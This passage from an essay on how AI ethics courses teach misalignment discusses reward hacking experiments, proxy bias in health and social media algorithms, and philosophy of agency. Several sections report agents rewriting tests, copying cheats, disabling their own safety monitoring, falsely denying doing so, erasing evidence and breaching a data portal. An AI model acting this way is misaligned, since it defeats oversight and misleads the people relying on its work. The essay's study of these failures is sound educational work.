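Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

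Models differed widely. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied hacks from teammates' code far more often than an OpenAI model did, so this result doesn't settle which company's models are safest.

The experiments were designed to elicit most of this cheating. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task had a faulty test. The main exception is the first-round cheating in the teams, which nobody planted and which was produced by a sentence that a real company might easily write.

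### Cases outside the laboratory

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The incidents happened while the agents were doing other work, not in tests set up by researchers.

Four days later, OpenAI described two more cases. The agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents had pursued their tasks too stubbornly, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

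If over-persistence is the right explanation, the agents removed an obstacle because their training had favoured finishing the task. That would be goal-directed misbehaviour, but not necessarily reward hacking, which requires an agent to obtain a score or reward in a way that defeats its purpose.

The most serious incident is harder to classify. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and that the Australian government did not find out until September. A breach like this could come from an agent pursuing its task by forbidden means, a software fault or a careless instruction. Before using it as an example of misalignment, an instructor would need to know what the agent had been trying to do.

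METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes a study for which METR had access to the most capable unreleased models used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

Some of the study's examples are closer to ordinary reward hacking. An OpenAI agent ignored an instruction to use particular software, then added code to erase evidence of how it had reached its answer, according to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*. An Anthropic agent used a loophole after a programmer had told it not to cheat or use workarounds. Both examples come from tests, so they are weaker evidence about everyday use than OpenAI's incidents. The researchers did not think any of the models could hide such behaviour on a large scale.

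### Do contrived tests exaggerate the problem?

A sceptic could accept these results but argue that the rates are misleading. Real programming tasks are usually possible, and real chess players can't edit the board. A test that rules out honest success measures what a model does in a situation it may seldom face. The models may also recognize that they are in a test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that some models mentioned being in a test in their reasoning. The researchers also acknowledge that they made some settings less realistic so that they would be easier to run.

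The sceptic is right that no single number describes how often GPT-5 cheats, since its rate ranged from 1% to 92% depending on the task and the wording of the prompt. The calculation for the coding agent also suggests that cheating should be most common on impossible tasks, because honest work earns no reward on them. A lecturer who cited ImpossibleBench to tell students that coding models cheat three-quarters of the time would therefore be misreading it.

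But the objection doesn't refute the claim that the behaviour occurs without such tests. OpenAI's researchers wanted the boat to race. METR wanted to measure how well o3 could program, and the model's exploits interfered with that measurement. Google discovered the silent hacks by analysing an existing training run. Zhong and colleagues quote a developer who complained that an AI assistant with failing tests "just casually deleted my test file". Their benchmark then reproduced this kind of cheating under controlled conditions.

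The results could also be biased if a model detects that it is being tested. It may treat the loophole as the intended solution if the task looks like a puzzle, which would inflate the rate, or behave better than usual if the task looks like a safety test, which would lower it.

The evidence from ordinary use has a different weakness: it rarely includes the total number of runs. Nineteen published incidents could be a tiny fraction of the work that OpenAI's agents did in 2026, and the company may not have noticed or published every case. METR's figures for o3 come closest to providing this total, because they count every run on tasks that nobody had designed to provoke cheating, but the rate of cheating was still more than 40 times higher on one set of tasks than on the other.

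## Misspecified objectives taught as bias and as platform harm

Students in AI ethics courses may learn about badly chosen proxies without encountering the word "misalignment". Bias appeared in 87% of the standalone courses that Garrett and colleagues studied, and the consequences of algorithms in 45%. A health algorithm and a social media feed, which fit these two topics, both optimized a measurable target that differed from what people wanted.

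### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The help is expensive, so they use software to decide who should get it. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used program with records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The bias arose as follows:

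1. The health system wanted to help the patients who would benefit most, and assumed that these were the patients with the greatest need.
2. Need has no single measure, so the developers trained the software to predict each patient's medical costs. Sicker patients usually cost more, and insurers already record costs.
3. The software made its predictions from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race.
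4. The predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995.
5. However, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, largely because they received less care.
6. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8.

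To put this formally, let *R* be the score and *Y* the outcome that matters. The score is unbiased in this sense if

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White]

This was roughly true when *Y* was cost, and false when *Y* was illness. Better cost predictions would not have helped.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect of a correction in two ways. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used information about how ill the patients turned out to be, which software would not have when selecting them.

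They also trained new versions of the software on different targets, which better indicates what a developer could achieve. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients and tried a target that combined health with cost. Under the original target, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The new target cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Doctors' judgement had corrected much less of the bias. They could consider patients' records alongside the scores before enrolling anyone, but the patients they enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if they had chosen at random among patients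 with similar scores.

### Ranking posts by engagement

In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted whether a user would engage with a tweet in any of ten ways, such as replying, retweeting or spending at least two minutes on it. Engagement was a proxy for what the user wanted to see.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this proxy on 806 US users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them. The table gives the differences between the two sets of tweets in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings varied.

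| Rating | Algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Engagement was somewhat useful as a proxy for what users wanted, since they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall. But it failed on political tweets, where the algorithm favoured posts that users said they wanted less.

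Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's tweets, about 20 per person, by what the user had said they wanted. This reduced anger and partisanship, but mainly by removing tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Stated preferences are therefore an imperfect proxy too, if the aim includes exposing people to opposing views. The re-ranking had only about 20 tweets to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, so it is weak evidence of what a platform could do with all the tweets available to it.

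The audit also covered a single point in time, so it doesn't show that the ranking made users more polarized in the long run. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect on polarization over periods of up to three months.

### Discrimination, advertising and democracy

Courses usually approach such cases through their effects on people. Garrett and colleagues found that COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, was a common example in classes on bias. Classes on recommender systems covered democracy, civil rights, confirmation bias and targeted advertising. An instructor can easily use targeted advertising to introduce the incentives of the companies that sell it. A class can discuss all these topics without asking what the ranking algorithm maximizes.

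The reading may go further than a week's heading suggests. Stoyanovich and Wood assign the whole health study in a week called "Fairness and Causality" in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a reader for a data science course at New York University. The study follows a comment by Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus, who attribute Black patients' lower costs to systemic racism that impeded their access to treatment. Students who do this reading learn how the proxy failed and why cost was a worse measure of need for Black patients.

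Fairness researchers also have their own terms for the problem. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) call it "target-construct mismatch", and *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) discusses "proxy labels".

### A poor target or an unforeseen strategy

In both the health case and the Twitter case, people chose a poor target. In specification gaming, the system also meets its target in a way nobody foresaw. The developers of the CoastRunners boat chose poorly when they rewarded points, but the boat learned to circle on its own.

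The manufacturer of the health software apparently didn't foresee the racial bias, but the bias resulted from ranking patients by cost, which the developers had designed the software to do. A clerk with a perfect list of next year's costs would have chosen a similarly biased group. Unlike the boat, which could act to raise its score, the software also couldn't raise anyone's costs to make its predictions come true.

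COMPAS belongs with the health software, although the best-known dispute about it concerns its errors rather than the target it predicts. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been labelled high risk. The company behind the score replied that it was calibrated, meaning that a given score implied the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

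Both claims can be true. Suppose 60% of people with a high score and 20% of people with a low score reoffend in both groups. If 50 out of 100 people in one group have high scores, 60 people in that group won't reoffend, and 20 of those 60 (33%) have a high score. If 25 out of 100 people in the other group have high scores, 70 won't reoffend, and 10 of those 70 (14%) have a high score. A calibrated score can't equalize these error rates when the groups reoffend at different rates, except in special cases such as perfect prediction.

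The training target is a separate problem. Courts can't observe every crime, so a recidivism score has to rely on recorded outcomes. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) points out that arrest data measure police activity better than they measure crime. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will have longer records for the same conduct. A score trained on those records can reproduce the difference without learning any new strategy.

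Engagement ranking is harder to classify. Twitter wanted engagement and got it, which suggests only that the target was poor. But the algorithm learned from users' behaviour which posts would draw a response, and it came to favour angry political tweets without explicit instructions. That looks more like what happened with the boat. A feed can also change the behaviour it learns from, because users follow accounts it shows them and writers may produce more of what it rewards.

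A feedback loop alone doesn't make this specification gaming. LaCroix describes a similar loop in predictive policing, where arrests in a neighbourhood lead the software to send more police there, who then make more arrests. This can happen without the software choosing its predictions to produce the loop. There would be a much better reason to class engagement ranking with the boat if there were evidence that a feed selected posts because they would make users easier to engage later. The audit compared feeds at one moment, so it couldn't provide that evidence. On present evidence, engagement ranking fits better with the health software.

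| System | Target people chose | What they wanted | Unforeseen strategy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health software | Medical costs | Patients in greatest need | No |
| Recidivism score | Recorded offences | Risk of new crimes | No |
| Engagement ranking | Replies, retweets, time spent | Posts that users value | Doubtful |
| CoastRunners boat | Points | Winning races | Yes |

The difference affects which remedy students learn. A better target removed most of the measured bias in the health software, which could not exploit the new target. A system that searches for strategies may find a way to exploit a new target, as a robot hand did when it was trained on human ratings and learned to look as if it were grasping an object. A course that covers only the health case teaches students to choose targets carefully, but not to check how a system pursues them.

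### Is bias a form of misalignment?

Some alignment researchers already treat bias as part of their subject. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) calls fairness and bias problems "fundamentally alignment problems", and *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) describes algorithmic bias as "social value misalignment". *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) identifies a cluster of 45 papers that treat alignment as measuring and reducing bias in language models.

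Applied to the health software, the argument goes like this:

1. A system is misaligned if its behaviour serves a different objective from the one its designers or users intended.
2. The health system intended to find the patients with the greatest need.
3. The software ranked patients by expected cost, which is a different objective.
4. The racial bias came from the difference between cost and need.
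5. The bias was therefore a case of misalignment.

The second premise is open to question. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that such programmes also aim to reduce costs. If a health system cared only about savings, the software served it well, however unfair the result. The manufacturer's work on a new target suggests that medical need mattered too, but doesn't prove that it was every buyer's main aim.

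LaCroix avoids this problem by asking whom a system is aligned with. Software can be aligned with its "shareholders", who build, use or profit from it, but misaligned with its "stakeholders", the people it affects. On this view, the patients' interests count regardless of what the health system wanted. But this broadens the first premise so much that misuse becomes hard to separate from misalignment, because a chatbot that writes a scam letter is misaligned with the victim even though it is aligned with the fraudster.

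Even if the argument works for the health software, it doesn't cover all bias. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish harms caused by incompetence from those caused by misdirected competence. A face recognition system that performs badly on dark-skinned women because its training data included too few of them has a reasonable objective but fails at it. The health software was competent at predicting the wrong thing. Only the health software's failure clearly fits the argument, so it is safer to conclude only that some bias is misalignment.

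Critics object that this language turns questions of power and justice into engineering problems. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that the technical focus of alignment research largely neglects the question of whose values AI should be aligned with and helps developers evade accountability. Narayanan (2025) makes a related criticism of fairness research in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* Even if COMPAS had shown no racial disparity, people could still object to jailing defendants for crimes they might commit, or to using a score that defendants can't easily challenge.

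Narayanan gives another example from 2016, when Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery based on cost and efficiency. White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a chosen neighbourhood. Narayanan argues that no definition of fairness can settle how far a company should go to offset past injustice, and that this is a matter for democratic politics. This is a good objection to treating such a case purely as misalignment, and it applies equally to an ethics class that treats bias purely as a gap between two statistics.

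One reply is that both descriptions can fit the same case. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) examined real incidents and found that the vocabulary of AI safety captured a range of the problems, but that understanding them more fully required a wider social framing. The health software supports this, since the technical description identifies the target that the developers needed to change, and the social one explains why Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients. Changing the target made the selection fairer, but did not by itself reduce the barriers that had kept Black patients from getting care.

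The reply is less helpful when people disagree about the goal itself. Even if COMPAS could measure the risk of future crime perfectly, a court would still need to justify jailing someone for a crime that hadn't happened, and a class that discussed only the proxy would miss that question.

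## Autonomy and agency: what courses mean and what the evidence requires

Computer scientists would call the CoastRunners boat an agent because it could act to raise its score, whereas the health software could only predict costs. AI ethics courses also discuss agents and autonomy, but they usually focus on whether a machine can deserve blame or how much control people should keep over it. Students can debate both questions without learning why a system pursues the wrong goal.

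### Two words with four meanings

| Sense | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Personal autonomy | A human being's capacity to govern their own life and choices | A patient refuses an operation after hearing the risks |
| Operational autonomy | A machine's capacity to act for some time without human direction | A Mars rover steers round a rock because signals from Earth take too long |
| Moral agency | The standing of something that people can hold morally responsible | A driver has to answer for running a red light |
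| Goal-directedness | Behaviour that adjusts to reach an end | A chess program changes its plan after its opponent's move |

A machine can have one of these properties and lack another. A landmine can work for years without human direction, but it explodes no matter what steps on it. A chess program adjusts to every move but needs someone to start the game.

Tollon discusses two meanings of "autonomy". In engineering, it means only that a system can act without substantial human control, whereas in moral philosophy it has traditionally been a basis for holding people responsible. "Agent" also has different meanings in the two fields. AI researchers often use it without implying that a system has experiences or can bear moral responsibility. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, contrasts this usage with the philosophical one. A student who takes both a machine learning course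 and an ethics course may learn a different meaning of "agent" in each.

### Which senses courses use

Operational autonomy is easy to find in the standalone courses Garrett and colleagues studied. Their automation category, which includes autonomous cars and weapons, appeared in 71% of them. At Oulu, Tuovinen and Rohunen covered autonomous weapons and surveillance in the second week. They also describe a module by Furey and Martin that adds the trolley problem to a technical AI course. In the problem, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one person. Students answered an exam question about the problem and discussed the ethics of their own projects.

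The trolley problem, when applied to self-driving cars, assumes that the car detects everyone on the road and will follow whatever rule people give it, so the scenario excludes both malfunction and misalignment.

Other classes deal with moral agency. A course site at the National Technical University of Athens has a copy of Sullins's *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (2006), which argues that a robot need not be a person to be a moral agent. Sullins requires, among other things, that people can explain the robot's behaviour only by ascribing to it a disposition or "intention" to do good or harm. That requirement would not fit o3's faked speed well, because a tendency to raise the score explains the behaviour without any such disposition or intention. *The Machine Question* (2012), a symposium collection, also covers what moral claims a machine might have on people. A class on robot rights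 is about how people should treat machines, so it may never cover how a machine comes to behave badly.

In engineering ethics textbooks, "autonomy" usually means personal autonomy, as Adams and colleagues' list of themes showed. The CS2023 guidelines pair human autonomy with oversight. Tuovinen and Rohunen refer to two senses of the word in their opening paragraph, mentioning both the growing autonomy of AI systems and threats to people's self-determination.

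Goal-directedness is much harder to find, and no syllabus study has counted it. *Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz, Grant and colleagues, 2018) lists the ethics topics of 14 Harvard computer science courses in which philosophers taught one or two sessions. The three topics for AI courses were machine learning and discrimination, machines and moral decision-making, and robots and work. None of the 14 titles or the eight weekly themes at Oulu refers to a system with the wrong goal. Tuovinen and Rohunen also summarize eight other courses, modules and teaching methods. The assignment on *I, Robot* and Asimov's laws comes closest to the subject.

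If goal-directed misbehaviour had been a routine topic in these courses, it should have appeared in at least a few of the 30 descriptions. However, short titles can omit a lot, and the session on moral decision-making may well have covered a machine's goals. Students are more likely to learn about goal-directedness in their technical classes, since goal-based agents are part of the CS2023 core.

### The responsibility gap

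A University of Athens course folder on weapons and drones includes Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which shaped much of the debate about autonomous machines. The paper begins with the usual way of assigning responsibility. The operator is responsible for what happens if the machine works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine has a flaw. Both rules depend on control, which the manufacturer passes to the operator by explaining what the machine will do.

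Matthias argues that when machines learn during use, there can be cases where nobody has enough control over the machine to be fairly held responsible for what it does. He calls this the responsibility gap. He imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, which costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory.

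One of Matthias's other examples is closer to misalignment. A robot pet can adjust its walk to improve its overall performance, and it learns to gallop because that saves battery power. While running around the flat, it collides with and injures a small child. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer, the parents or nobody is responsible.

An engineer would also want to know why the robot's measure of performance left out the safety of children. The answer could prevent another injury, whoever is responsible for this one. An instructor who already assigns the paper could introduce misspecified objectives by adding one question about the robot pet.

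Matthias argues that errors in reinforcement learning are unavoidable because the system learns by trial and error. This explains some failures well. A lift, for example, may have to try a few bad waiting positions before it finds a good one. But such errors should become rarer as the system learns, while reward hacking can become more common, as it did when a small model learned during training to overwrite its tests. A student who knew only Matthias's explanation might recommend more of the same training and make the problem worse.

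Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, examine responsibility and liability given the limits on predicting what learning robots will do. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) asks whether an agent that changes its own program could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

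The experiments on reward hacking make the responsibility gap narrower for coding agents than Matthias suggests. A developer may not know which trick an agent will use, but can now expect that it will sometimes game its tests. Few people would excuse the owner of a dog known to bite because the owner couldn't predict whom it would bite next. It remains unclear how to divide responsibility among the company that trained the model, the company that deployed it and the programmer who gave it access to the files.

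### Agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that a machine can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. Whether something counts as an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning the set of features an observer chooses to consider. At a given level, an agent needs three properties:

- Interactivity: the system and its environment can act on each other
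- Autonomy: the system can change its state without an outside stimulus
- Adaptability: the system can change the rules by which its state changes

If such an agent can do good or harm, Floridi and Sanders count it as a moral agent.

Floridi's *The Ethics of Information* (2013) illustrates the idea with Menace, a set of 304 matchboxes that "learns" noughts and crosses. Each box stands for a position and contains coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator chooses a move by drawing a bead at random. After a loss, the operator removes the bead for each move played. After a draw, the operator doubles each of those beads, and after a win, quadruples them. If the first box starts with one bead for each of three openings, one win raises the chance of repeating the winning opening from 1/3 to 2/3.

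Someone who watches Menace play many games sees an opponent that adapts, but at the level of the boxes it is not an agent, because fixed rules determine how beads are added and removed.

Menace is also a simple example of learning from reward. If the operator confused the two rules and quadrupled the beads after draws instead of wins, Menace would tend to learn to draw games it could have won. The boxes would still work, and the operator's mistake would explain the result without any need to suppose that Menace wanted anything. Floridi uses Menace for a different purpose, but a class that reads the chapter could try this variation.

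Floridi answers the objection that machines have no goals by saying that they can have them, but he leaves goals out of the three criteria because they would not distinguish a human from a machine. So even this account, which is unusually willing to call machines moral agents, does not direct students to what a machine is optimizing. *Levels of abstraction and morality* criticizes the three criteria and the attempt to derive moral agency from them.

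Floridi doesn't want to blame machines. He calls a machine "accountable" when it is the source of a harm and needs re-engineering, but he still holds its designers responsible for how they built it. He compares such machines to search-and-rescue dogs, which save lives even though the search is only a game to them.

Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), reaches the opposite verdict on moral agency. On the traditional account that Johnson uses, an action has to meet five conditions:

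1. The agent has mental states, including an intention to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly.
3. The mental states cause the outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect.
5. The effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm.

Johnson thinks computers can plausibly meet every condition except the one about mental states. Two people can have the same beliefs and desires about a third person, yet only one picks up a gun, and Johnson attributes the difference to an intention that comes from freedom. Some computer programs may be unpredictable, but nobody knows whether that resembles human freedom in the way that matters.

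Johnson does not conclude that computers are morally neutral. If soldiers bury a landmine and it kills a child years later, neither they nor its designer may have meant to harm that child, but their purposes still explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. Johnson applies the same reasoning to a program that learns better ways to break into computers. Its designer and user may not know exactly what it does, but they took the risk of releasing it.

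This is a good account of who should answer for o3's faked speed, but it explains less about why the model faked it. A developer who wants to fix a learning program still has to find out what it learned, even if, as Johnson would say, people programmed how it learns.

### Predicting behaviour without settling whether there is a mind

Dennett (1981) offers a way to study that question without deciding whether a machine has mental states in any deeper sense. *True Believers* describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that a thing will work as designed, which is enough to predict when an alarm clock will ring. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. People use this stance when they predict that a chess computer won't take a knight because it would then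 lose a rook.

The design stance predicts a system's behavior from its designers' purpose. Those predictions fail when something breaks, and they can also fail when every part works but the system is misaligned. o3 returned the answer from the scoring software instead of producing a fast program, which makes sense if its goal was a high score but not if its goal was to write fast code.

The hard part is choosing the right goal to attribute to a system. Dennett advises people to attribute the desires a system ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. If the system is misaligned, that rule could lead them to attribute the goal its designers intended. People therefore also need evidence about what training rewarded and what the system does when its options change.

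In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett argued that something is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategy for explaining and predicting it. According to a passage quoted in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), some computers are intentional systems whether or not any computer can be conscious. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* presents these ideas in a philosophy course, so students may know them without having applied them to a coding model.

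The more recent *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) proposes five dimensions that the word "agent" usually combines: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's help), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons). A system can rank high on some and low on others. For instance, a language model that only produces text has no efficacy, while a coding agent that edits files has at least some.

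In Dung's basic sense, a system is goal-directed if it aims for certain states in many different situations and tends to maintain them despite disturbances. Aiming for a state requires no deeper mental state, only that attributing the goal helps people predict, understand or control the system's behaviour. A chess program meets this condition, but a pocket calculator doesn't, because saying that it wants correct answers adds nothing to what people already know. Acting for reasons is more demanding, and Dung proposes that it involves beliefs and the ability to reflect on one's reasons.

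This distinction would be useful in an ethics course because students could agree that a coding agent pursues the goal of passing tests and still disagree about whether it has beliefs, deserves rights or can bear blame.

Some philosophers would rather not call such systems agents. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* disputes Floridi's view that language models lack intelligence, which he expresses by calling them "intelligence-free" agents. But it also proposes reserving "agent" for systems that things can be "up to". A coding model might fail that test and still rewrite files that a programmer then has to deal with. For AI safety, *Grokking the Intentional Stance* suggests asking how much sense it makes to consider a system as an agent instead of debating whether it is one.

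### Do machines misbehave, or only people?

Doubts about machine agency can lead to a tempting argument:

1. Machines are not moral agents.
2. Only moral agents can misbehave.
3. So apparent misbehaviour by a machine is always human error or misuse.

Few people would say outright that if a robot isn't conscious, only people's actions need investigating, but some teaching material could lead a student who finds conscious robots implausible to that conclusion. *The Responsibility Gap*, a post on a Temple University site, asks whether the people who made a harmful robot are responsible or the robot itself is, "considering it has a sort of artificial consciousness".

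Floridi and Sanders would reject the claim that machines are not moral agents. Even if it is true, the claim that only moral agents can misbehave is more of a problem, because it depends on what "misbehave" means. It is true almost by definition if the word means doing something blameworthy, but false if it means behaving contrary to what people wanted, as puppies and toddlers often do. Tuovinen and Rohunen use the word in this looser sense when they suggest that courses discuss "misbehaving AI algorithms".

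The argument works only by switching between these meanings. Under the strict meaning, it shows that machines don't deserve blame, which doesn't help explain why o3 faked its speed. Under the loose meaning, the second premise is false.

"Human error" is ambiguous too. If it covers every human decision that contributed to a harm, then all machine failures are human errors, even the breakdown of a camera that someone chose to install, and the term no longer helps anyone find the fault. If it means a mistake that a careful person would have avoided, some reward hacking isn't human error. OpenAI's researchers had a sensible reason to reward points in CoastRunners, and the proof by Skalse and colleagues suggests that even a carefully chosen proxy will often leave room for hacking.

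A developer who knows that a model games its tests and gives it write access to those tests anyway has still made a careless, avoidable mistake. But showing that a developer was careless requires evidence about the developer, and it doesn't follow from the fact that machines aren't moral agents.

People remain responsible, even though the rest of the argument fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes responsibility for what has happened from duties about what should happen next. If a coding agent damages a project, someone may owe the client compensation, and someone should protect the test files before the next job. Neither obligation depends on whether the agent deserves blame. Floridi and Johnson can agree on this despite their dispute over moral agency.

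### A thermostat, a car, a weapon and a coding agent

None of the machines below is a moral agent on Johnson's account, so moral agency can't explain why they cause harm in different ways.

| Case | Operational autonomy | Goal-directedness | Personal autonomy at stake | Course framing that predicts the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat that heats a room | Yes, for one task | Minimal | Hardly any | Goal-based agents in a technical AI class |
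| Car with a failed sensor | Yes | Yes | Pedestrians did not choose the risk | Safety and malfunction |
| Weapon that hits its assigned target | Yes | Yes | The victims lose all choice | Weapons, law and human control |
| Coding agent that rewrites its tests | Yes | Yes | The user decides on false information | Misspecified objectives |

Something as ordinary as a thermostat can be goal-directed. It turns the heating on when the room cools and off when it warms up, and Dennett is willing to describe it as believing that the room has reached the right temperature. If it hangs above a lamp, it will switch off the heating while the room is still cold, because the temperature at its sensor has become a bad proxy for the temperature of the room. The thermostat can't search for other ways to warm its sensor, so this is not specification gaming. Floridi doesn't fully count it as an agent, because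 he classes a thermostat as interactive and adaptable but not autonomous.

The car's sensor has stopped supplying accurate information. The first lecture at Oulu, which opened with a fatal crash, prepares students for this kind of case. A class on the trolley problem would help less, because the dilemma arises only if the car can detect the pedestrian.

If operators assign an autonomous weapon a hospital as its target and it strikes the hospital, it has done what they intended. The wrong lies in their choice, and better aim would only make the attack more effective. A course on autonomous weapons should cover this case well. It might also cover a weapon that picks the wrong target, but students would then need to find out whether its sensor failed, its operators gave a bad order or its training rewarded the wrong thing.

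The coding agent's software works, and its user wanted a correct program. Several common framings suggest explanations for what the agent does to the tests, and the experiments described earlier allow a rough comparison of those explanations.

| Explanation | What one would expect | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear instructions | Clear instructions largely solve the problem | They did for GPT-5 on short problems, but not on large software projects |
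| Malfunction | Better training makes it rarer | Further reinforcement learning made specification gaming more common in four pairs of models |
| Misuse | A user asked for the cheating | Models cheated when instructions forbade it |
| A hostile or conscious machine | It requires malice or awareness | A calculation from rewards predicts it without either |
| A misspecified objective | Cheating occurs where it scores better than honest work | Models cheated on tests that honest work could not pass |

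Misspecified objectives best explain these results, although unclear instructions account for part of them. Malfunction remains possible in some cases, such as the ambiguous task that METR left off its list. A course that taught all five explanations would prepare students to look for evidence that distinguishes between them.

### Talking about machines as if they had minds

Words such as "wants", "cheats" and "lies" usually describe people, and they can mislead when applied to machines. Johnson warns that speaking "as if" computers had mental states stretches the meaning of "mental" and blurs what moral agency is. In practice, saying "The AI lied to its users" can also make the machine seem responsible instead of the company that released it.

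Dennett and Dung reply that attributing a goal to a system can be a claim about its behaviour. "The agent wanted to pass the tests" can mean that, across many tasks, it took actions that raised the number of passed tests, including actions that its instructions prohibited. Researchers can check that claim, and it implies nothing about feelings or an inner life. It also doesn't reduce the company's responsibility.

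Google's engineers could measure how often a model mentioned its hacks in its reasoning without deciding whether it meant to conceal the others. To call the omissions deception, they would need more evidence, for example that the model left hacks out mainly when its overseers would otherwise have found out. Until someone has that evidence, "unmentioned hacks" is a safer description.

A behavioural definition of agency can also be too broad. Dennett tells of an electrician who said that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground. Thinking of it that way helped protect a water pump, but physics explains lightning without mentioning wants. Nobody can yet predict much about a large language model from its physical details, so talk of goals is more useful for the model than it is for lightning.

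Attributing a goal to an agent is useful only if the goal is specific enough that evidence could count against it. "Pass the tests" and "do what the user seems to want" could both explain why an agent rewrites a test, especially if the user has asked for a program that passes. A researcher could distinguish between them by telling the agent that the user would prefer an honest failure. If the agent still rewrites the test, "do what the user seems to want" becomes a much less plausible explanation.

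## Courses that teach misalignment as a technical problem

Several universities now offer AI safety courses, which mainly teach how to prevent AI systems from behaving harmfully. Most of the courses below are in computer science departments, and many of the students taking them test or train models themselves. For example, a student might give a coding agent an impossible task, vary the instructions and record when the agent cheats.

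### Safety courses and ethics courses

In *Beyond Prompting* (2026), Phan, Kamioka and Nguyen compared course descriptions from Japan and elsewhere, looking for courses that help students recognize how AI systems fail, plan tests for those failures and argue for remedies. They distinguish this from AI ethics, which they say focuses on values, norms and effects on society.

The university safety courses examined mostly combined how models work, safety concepts such as alignment, and practice in testing. Stanford's undergraduate course CS120 emphasizes interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and attacks on models. Berkeley's student-run introductory course includes two or three small projects. In Japan, course descriptions leaned towards ethics. For instance, the University of Tokyo's "AI and Social Justice" covers hiring, policing and healthcare through case discussions,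 workshops and a paper of five to ten pages.

Phan and colleagues rated the Tokyo course's technical practice as "limited", but they gave an MIT ethics course for engineers the same rating, so the contrast may have more to do with the type of course than the country. They call their scan illustrative, and its table has only nine entries. The scan is also inconsistent about Princeton's COS597Q, since the text describes coding projects based on technical safety papers while the table rates the course's technical practice as "limited".

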